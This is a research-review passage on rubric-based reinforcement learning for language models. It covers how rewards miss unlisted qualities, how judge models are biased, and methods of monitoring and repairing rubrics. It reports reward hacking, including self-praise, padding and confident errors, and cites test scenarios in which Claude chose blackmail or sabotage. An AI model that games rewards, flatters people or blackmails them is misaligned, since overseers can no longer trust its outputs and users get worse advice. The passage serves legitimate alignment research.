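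Training changed the answers in line with the weights. The share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. But the panel's safety rating fell slightly, so the extra disclaimers don't seem to have made the advice safer.

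After training, the answers met even the few criteria about truth slightly more often (39.1% against 36.2%), although their rating for factual correctness fell. A judge checking about 26 criteria in one pass may search less thoroughly for errors than one told to count them.

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Meeting more "include this" criteria correlated with length (0.53), number of claims (0.44) and number of false claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). Longer answers apparently contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

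It is important to compare answers to the same prompt, because pooling all prompts hides the link between higher rubric scores and more false claims. Hard prompts tend to have both low scores and many errors.

These are correlations, and the researchers say they don't establish the cause. They also trained only one policy per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. A separate experiment by Ryu and colleagues helps with both problems. They trained the same model on the same medical prompts, and GPT-5.4, given the same instructions for judging without a rubric, preferred the trained policy only 10.6% of the time. When they changed the reward to also measure how much of each answer was necessary and correct, the policy won 68.0% of the time. On HealthBench prompts, the change raised the win rate from 22.1% to 74.1%.

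That is good evidence that the omission caused the decline, at least as these judges measured it. But the judges were instructed to look for correct and concise answers, so a policy trained directly for those qualities had an advantage.

### Whether the judges are biased

The judges who worked "without a rubric" still had instructions that listed the five dimensions in the table and required them to count false claims. Under those instructions, an answer with many items, several of them wrong, should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. So the study compares a rubric for each prompt with a fixed set of attributes and an overall verdict. The instructions steer the judges against the kind of answer that training produced, which is reasonable if such answers are worse but makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Qualities missing from both lists, such as honesty about uncertainty,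 could have changed without anyone noticing.

Another difficulty is that the scale for factual correctness counts errors without adjusting for length. One or two errors earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. Suppose the policy's answer before training makes ten claims, one of them false. If its answer after training is 2.8 times as long and has the same error rate, it contains about three false claims, so the score drops from 5 to 3 even though each claim is as reliable as before. A patient is still worse off reading three false claims than one, but the remedy might be shorter answers rather than training the policy to know more medicine.

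The best-known biases of judge models would have helped the trained policy. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. When all summaries were held to a fixed length budget, the slightly longer one won 57%.

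However, not every model prefers longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding substance, then had five models compare the two versions, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer version 40 percentage points more often than the shorter one. GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter version by 12 points. Four of the five models also strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content.

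So a simple bias toward long, heavily formatted answers can't explain why the panel preferred the untrained model. But the panel's models are newer than Soumik's, and their instructions may have turned a bias toward length into a bias against it. A developer could check this by repeating the comparison on pairs of similar length, and again with the panel told only to pick the better answer, without any dimensions named.

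Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts and found that they agreed reasonably well on whether an answer met a criterion. That doesn't show that doctors would share the panel's overall preference for the untrained model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real cases in which more than 400 physicians gave ratings that differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that judge models and clinicians disagreed even about completeness, the one dimension on which the trained policy improved.

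### Before training: pairs that differ in one quality

These studies suggest a three-stage procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole and its thresholds are only suggestions. It starts with pairs of answers that are alike on every listed quality but differ in one unlisted quality. Soumik's padded answers are a good model. A developer could take 50 good answers and damage the same quality in each, for instance by replacing "studies disagree about this" with a firm statement of one side. Someone should then check that the edit left the listed qualities alone. The draft reward scores both versions, and there are three possible results:

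- The damaged version usually scores lower. The reward already responds to this quality, even though the list doesn't name it.
- The scores hardly differ. Nothing protects the quality, and it may fall if it competes with a listed one. Training can go ahead if the developer tracks this quality throughout, unless losing it could cause serious harm.
- The damaged version usually scores higher. Training would reward the damage, so the run should not start.

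If the damaged version were equally likely to score higher or lower than the original, it would win 33 or more of 50 untied pairs only about 2% of the time, so 33 wins is a reasonable point at which to stop. The test also needs control pairs in which one answer is plainly better on a listed quality. Soumik included 25 pairs, each made up of a complete answer and a cut-off copy. If the reward doesn't separate those, finding no difference for other edits means little.

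A policy won't necessarily exploit a weakness in its reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to the judge's score for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. It took 68 to 116 steps in the three runs where the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was rarer in good answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but faults that already appear in many good answers are probably the most important to monitor.

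### During training: length, claims and comparisons

Every 20 to 25 training steps, the developer can have the policy answer a fixed set of about 300 prompts that it isn't training on. The developer records the length of each answer and the number of factual claims in it, and has a strong model estimate how many of those claims are false. A panel of judge models from several families also compares the new answers with earlier ones, without seeing the rubric. Each judge should see every pair of answers in both orders. When Zarei and colleagues made judges pick a winner between closely matched summaries, swapping the order reversed up to 53% of the verdicts. Allowing ties and asking for reasons on each criterion reduced the disagreement.

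Comparing the policy only with the untrained model can hide a decline during training. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a small model on chat rubrics and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares pairs of answers. Its win rate started at 61.75%, peaked at 70.79%, and averaged 67.41% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the rubric score kept rising. The final policy was better than the untrained model but worse than an earlier version of itself. The panel should therefore also compare new answers with those from the best checkpoint so far.

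In the same run, the policy met fewer and fewer of the conciseness criteria, and its answers grew 38% longer between steps 400 and 600. Conciseness was on the list, but it had too little weight relative to the other criteria to prevent this. Developers should therefore track each group of criteria separately, as well as the qualities they left off the list.

An independent quality measure can add another check. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, a paper that also proposes a remedy, graded their policies every 20 steps on outside benchmarks. Two judges scored the same answers: the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger "gold" judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gold judge cost 20 times as much, which is why they didn't train against it. They tracked four quantities:

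1. the gold judge's score;
2. the gap between the two judges' scores;
3. the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the gold judge rejected;
4. the reward on the training rubrics.

In medicine, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

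Yang and colleagues interpret the divergence of the two curves, not the size of the gap between them. If the gold judge always marked five points too low, its whole curve would be five points lower, but this fixed bias couldn't make one score fall as the other rises. The researchers acknowledge that a bias that grows as the answers change could. For example, the judge might dislike long answers, and the answers get longer during training.

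The gold judge also uses a rubric, so it can miss whatever that rubric omits. On HealthBench, the score of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy under the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A test that uses outside rubrics therefore still needs comparisons made without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the "self-internalization gap". It measures how much the policy's ordinary answers differ from those it writes when given the rubric. The gap closely tracked the panel's rubric scores and showed when training with the weak judge had stopped helping. But it measures only progress towards the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

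Some results call for a closer look and others for stopping. Longer answers alone aren't a reason to stop, because the extra text may be useful. The run should stop if any of the following appears at two checks in a row while the reward is still rising:

- False claims per answer have increased on the same prompts. The share of false claims isn't enough, since it can stay level while their number triples.
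- The policy wins less than 44% of comparisons against the untrained model or its own best checkpoint. With 300 prompts, chance can move a win rate near 50% by about six points either way.
- The gold score has fallen clearly below its peak.

The prompts should come from the subject of the training, because a general benchmark can miss the damage. One of Wang and colleagues' policies learned to praise its own answers, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, was 10.5, close to the untrained model's 10.3.

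Reading early and late answers side by side also helps, since an answer can look fine on its own. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that made these comparisons across the training logs. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, while monitors that read each step in isolation missed it in three.

### After training: readers with no list

Automated checks mostly find faults that somebody thought to measure, so the last stage needs people. Readers see answers from the trained policy and the earlier model in random order, without knowing which is which. They choose the better answer and explain why before seeing the attributes or the rubric. Some readers should be specialists with time to check facts, because Hosking and colleagues found that ordinary raters miss errors in assertive answers. Others should read whole conversations, where subtle harm is easier to see.

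The sample has to be fairly large. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, though a reader still has to notice it.

The developer should not release the policy if the readers prefer the earlier model, or if a specialist confirms even one dangerous fault that the earlier model didn't have. The developer should also delay the release if someone objects but can't say exactly what is wrong. When testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off, OpenAI could have asked them for examples, built pairs of answers that differed only in the suspected fault, and checked which answer got the higher reward.

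Readers' approval isn't conclusive either, since people often like flattery and confident guesses. A clear failure in the earlier tests for flattery or confident guessing should block the release, even if readers are happy.

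## Changing the reward so that unlisted qualities still count

Making unlisted qualities count requires changing the reward itself. Stopping a run when an unlisted quality falls limits the damage but leaves the reward as it was. A stronger judge model isn't enough either, since Mahmoud and colleagues saw answers get worse under a strong one. An overall score or a broad principle can reward a quality that nobody has named. Other remedies involve finding qualities the list lacks or changing how the listed ones count.

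### An overall score beside the attributes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put both kinds of score in one reward model, called SMORM. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector of numbers, and two small output layers read it. One layer gives an overall score and learns from preference pairs. The other gives a score for each attribute and learns from ratings such as HelpSteer2's. Training minimises the sum of their average errors, so both kinds of data shape the shared vector:

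error = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + (predicted attribute scores − actual ratings)²

The researchers argue that each part corrects the other. An overall score can end up rewarding any superficial feature that preferred answers happen to share, but a vector that also has to predict the attributes must capture finer differences in quality. Attribute ratings are scarce, and the more plentiful preference pairs compensate by helping to separate good answers from bad ones in the shared vector.

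To test this, they optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, using prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. A larger preference model then scored the answers. They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates up to 405 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Averaging two separately trained models, one for the overall score and one for the attributes, helped in reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling it did worse than an ordinary overall score, because the attribute model was weak. SMORM did better than either approach in both tests, and its overall score alone worked about as well as the average of both layers. The attribute ratings covered only answers already in the preference data, so the improvement came from extra labels, not extra text.

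A theorem in the paper gives a reason why the overall score might be enough:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

Here c and ε are constants, and the proof assumes that attribute ratings and preferences tend to agree. A higher overall score raises only the guaranteed minimum for the attribute average. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, an overall score of 2 guarantees an attribute average of at least 0, and a score of 3 guarantees at least 0.5. The actual average could still fall from 2 to 0.5 as the overall score rises from 2 to 3.

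The overall score can reward an unlisted quality if the raters' choices reflected it. But it also rewards whatever else swayed the raters, including length, flattery and a confident tone. Training on attributes doesn't remove these biases, because the overall layer can still use any feature that predicts the choices. The larger model that scored the answers had also learned from preferences, so the experiment could not reveal a bias that both models shared.

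### One broad principle as a catch-all

A principle can be broad enough to cover faults its author never thought of. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested an extreme case of such a principle in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained two 175-billion-parameter preference models on labels from a language model. For one, the labelling model followed principles aimed at five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. For the other, it followed a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

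On multiple-choice questions about these and related traits, the general preference model was only slightly worse at favouring the harmless answer. The researchers also trained a policy on its scores. This policy stated a desire for power less often than one trained with a constitution that targeted harmful answers directly, and crowdworkers found it almost as harmless. Larger models generalised better from the single principle, but detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

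A broad principle can therefore penalise an unlisted fault if the judge model already recognises it as a fault. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves important value questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, and that any resulting bias may be hard to detect before release. The test questions also concerned openly stated desires, which are much easier to recognise than a confident guess.

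Broad instructions have worked less well as measures of everyday quality. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to search for sources and write research reports. With one general rubric for every prompt, the model's score fell on three of four benchmarks, including from 37.5 to 36.0 on HealthBench, but rose from 73.4 to 80.6 on the fourth. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) added a fixed set of requirements to human-written rubrics. The policy's win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and rose from 52.4% to 53.8% on Arena-Hard. A broad principle is probably most useful as one item alongside specific ones, mainly to catch obvious harm.

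### Teaching the policy the reasons

A developer can also teach principles to the policy instead of the judge model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

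In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, without facing any such temptations itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice brought the rate down to about 1%, whereas matching that with the transcripts of resisted temptation took about 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

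In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

A model that gives an overall score can miss a quality in settings its training data didn't cover. The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, and this worked even worse than selecting them with a judge model that checked whether the assistant had resisted. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

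These methods leave the reward unchanged and improve the policy's behaviour before it is trained on that reward. In Wang and Huang's model, that might lower λ, the share of behaviour that follows the reward instead of the designer's real aims. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so it didn't test whether good behaviour survives a reward that works against it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would, and they say developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

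### Repairing the list before training

The padded paracetamol answer exposed a hole in its rubric by earning full marks while making a false claim. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for such answers automatically. Their system, RubricArmor, alternates between two steps:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the judge model gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect.
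2. A repairing model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and ends early if several in a row produce no accepted revision. It checks for loose criteria as well as missing ones. In one example, a rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. In another, a criterion required a definition of convergence but didn't specify what it had to contain, so a wrong definition passed.

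On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was 72.8% when the system wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric, and 71.7% when it looked for exploits without writing answers, so both parts contributed. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings.

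RubricArmor can't reward a quality that isn't on its list, but it can add the quality to the list. How much a criterion covers depends on its wording. A criterion requiring answers to place Paris in Europe would miss other false statements about Paris. A criterion against any false statement would cover those too, but the judge model would need more knowledge to apply it.

Excellent answers can expose gaps too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's mistakes about the best answers matter most. Their argument starts from the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

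new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, training increases the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 by a factor of 148 relative to an answer with a reward of 0.5. The trained policy seldom writes low-scoring answers, so it hardly matters if the reward ranks them wrongly. In the researchers' calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible result once the policy had moved a moderate distance from the starting model.

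The method collects answers from strong models, scores them with the current rubric and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then writes criteria for whatever distinguishes them, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for saying that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows the results of training on health prompts with different rubrics, with win rates measured against a stronger version of the same model.

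| Answers compared to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a better model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the better model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from several excellent models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, which biases the comparison towards the refined rubrics. The HealthBench scores, which are based on physicians' criteria, support the same conclusion. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

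This method mostly finds things that excellent answers include. Only 6.6% of the changes to health rubrics added a penalty or prohibition, and 1.8% concerned risk or safety. The method therefore works best alongside a search for bad answers that score well.

### Revising the list during training

A policy may develop faults that no earlier answer had. The theory of incomplete rewards also suggests choosing the listed qualities again as the policy changes. Rezaei and colleagues do this at every training step. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the original rubric.

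The researchers give a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric has only some of them. The error in each training update is then at most

(a factor for how sharply the policy responds to updates) × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria)

If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10, adding one with a weight of 4 lowers this limit by 40%. This assumes that the new criterion belongs on the list and has the right weight.

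The policy trained on human-written rubrics alone won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, and the policy trained with added criteria won 55.0%. Much of that gain seems to come from longer answers. After adjusting for length, the untrained model scored 28.2%, the policy trained on human rubrics 28.0%, and the one with added criteria 30.4%. Some of the added criteria covered qualities that the original rubrics left out, including evidence, practicality and the handling of uncertainty.

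Under its instructions, the comparing model must base every criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. This discourages the model from inventing requirements, but if neither answer expresses doubt, the comparison gives no basis for a criterion about candour.

Shao and colleagues combine evolving criteria with web searches. Before training, a model searches for each question and writes permanent criteria from what it finds. During training, it reads all the policy's answers to a prompt and writes positive criteria that reward strengths or useful new facts the rubric doesn't cover. It also writes negative criteria that penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. Without these additions, average performance was up to two points lower, and the gap grew as training went on.

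The system keeps the list short by deleting added criteria on which all the answers get the same score, then keeping those whose scores vary most. This favours common faults over rare ones. With yes-or-no scores, a criterion that half of eight answers fail has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single answer fails has 0.33. The system also deletes a criterion that every answer fails, even if it describes the policy's worst fault. The deletion doesn't affect the current training step, because the training method uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. But the criterion will be missing when a later answer meets it. Essential qualities therefore belong in the permanent part of the rubric.

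People revise their standards as they read, too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals using a tool for evaluating language models' outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out those criteria. Even those who graded some outputs first kept refining their criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before reading outputs. Nine people are a small sample, but the finding fits Sadler's account of teachers who discover a missing criterion while marking.

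Drift also makes progress harder to measure, because scores from before and after a revision are on different scales. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this by evaluating every policy on the same human-written rubrics, without adding the new criteria.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, revise criteria for a different reason. They found that judge models often give credit for content that isn't there. One rubric required an answer to ask where a patient lived, but the judge model passed an answer that only noted that guidelines vary by region. In a larger test, they deleted the required content from 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%.

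MetaRubric scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. Only the lowest of these scores counts. It then adjusts the total:

reward = min(rubric score, support for all claims) × (1 + quality) / 2

Quality is the lowest of three ratings, for relevance, coherence and concision. The formula that divides by the positive weights alone gives the short paracetamol answer 0.8 and the padded one 1.0. If a judge model rates the padded answer 0.8 for support and 0.6 for concision, and finds no such fault in the short one, the padded answer's reward drops to 0.64 and the short answer wins. These checks protect accuracy and brevity on every prompt, but only because the designers listed those two qualities.

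Between stages of training, MetaRubric also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds the policy often fails. The revisions must preserve the meaning of the original rubric. This prevents the list from drifting towards whatever the policy already does, but it also means that qualities missing from the original rubric stay missing. Policies trained with MetaRubric were 6.0 to 20.4 points more accurate on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, than policies trained with an ordinary judge. On HealthBench-Hard, they scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher.

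### Changing how the items count

A policy can exploit a criterion more easily if the criterion earns points at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, a different Yang and colleagues randomly hide about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. In a variant, they hide similar criteria together. If a rubric states the same criterion in three ways and each version independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding them as a group raises this to 50%.

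The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training for an 8-billion-parameter policy, along with its highest score at any point.

| Subject | Criteria hidden | Late average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Science | none | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| Science | about 50% | 57.4 | 69.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks with and without dropout differ much less than the late averages, so a developer who can identify the best checkpoint may gain little from dropout. It needs only one extra line of code and no extra verdicts, but it can't reward an unlisted quality because every criterion it uses comes from the original list.

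Even when items are hidden at random, an answer can miss the one essential point and make up the marks with easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by sorting each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and awarding a group's combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For an emergency, the groups might be ruling out dangers, investigating, and deciding where to send the patient. In the paracetamol rubric, the maximum dose and the warning about cold remedies could form a group worth 8 points. An answer that included the warning but not the maximum dose would get 3 points from an ordinary sum and nothing from the group.

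Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points regardless of what else the answer contains. These clauses can cover harms missing from the original criteria. Recommending a needless high-risk test hardly changed the ordinary reward, but it lowered the grouped reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model both ways. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, and appropriateness is its score on physicians' consensus criteria, which the training didn't use.

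| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on an ordinary sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. The policy trained on a sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" in about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The policy trained on groups met both in 5,300 characters.

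Even so, grouping left appropriateness well below the untrained model's level. Easy groups can still compensate for a failed one, and large groups may give a weak policy too little to learn from. A policy that meets each of four criteria half the time, independently, earns the group's points in only 6% of its answers. Grouping also matters less in some subjects, such as creative and other writing, where judge models given no rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on an ordinary sum to the untrained model.

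### An order of use

Researchers have mostly tested these remedies separately, so the order below is a judgement based on the resources each one needs and on which ones depend on others.

1. Search the draft list for gaps with bad answers that score well, then with pairs of excellent answers. The later steps all work better with a sound list.
2. Group the criteria that an answer must meet together and write a failure clause for each group. Leave merely desirable items on their own.
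3. Add an overall score or a broad principle with a small weight. First use pairs of answers that differ in one respect to check that it doesn't favour length, flattery or unjustified confidence.
4. During training, compare new answers with older ones and add criteria for the faults that appear. Keep essential criteria even when every answer meets them, and track progress with a fixed rubric that isn't part of the reward.
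5. Use dropout for long runs, and still keep the best checkpoint.

A developer who controls the earlier stages of training can also teach the policy the reasons behind the list before any of this begins.

Every method of revising a list works only if a person or model first detects the fault. RubricArmor's quality judge has to detect a defect before the system will repair the rubric, and a model that compares answers has to identify the worse one. Either could miss the false claim about swelling for the same reason that the original judge model did. A comparing model that rates confident answers as more helpful could even add a criterion that rewards guessing. Where an answer key exists, a reward for calibrated confidence avoids this problem. But if a user comes to regret, months later, having followed a model's advice, no comparison of answers will show it, and the developer has to hear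 about it from the user.
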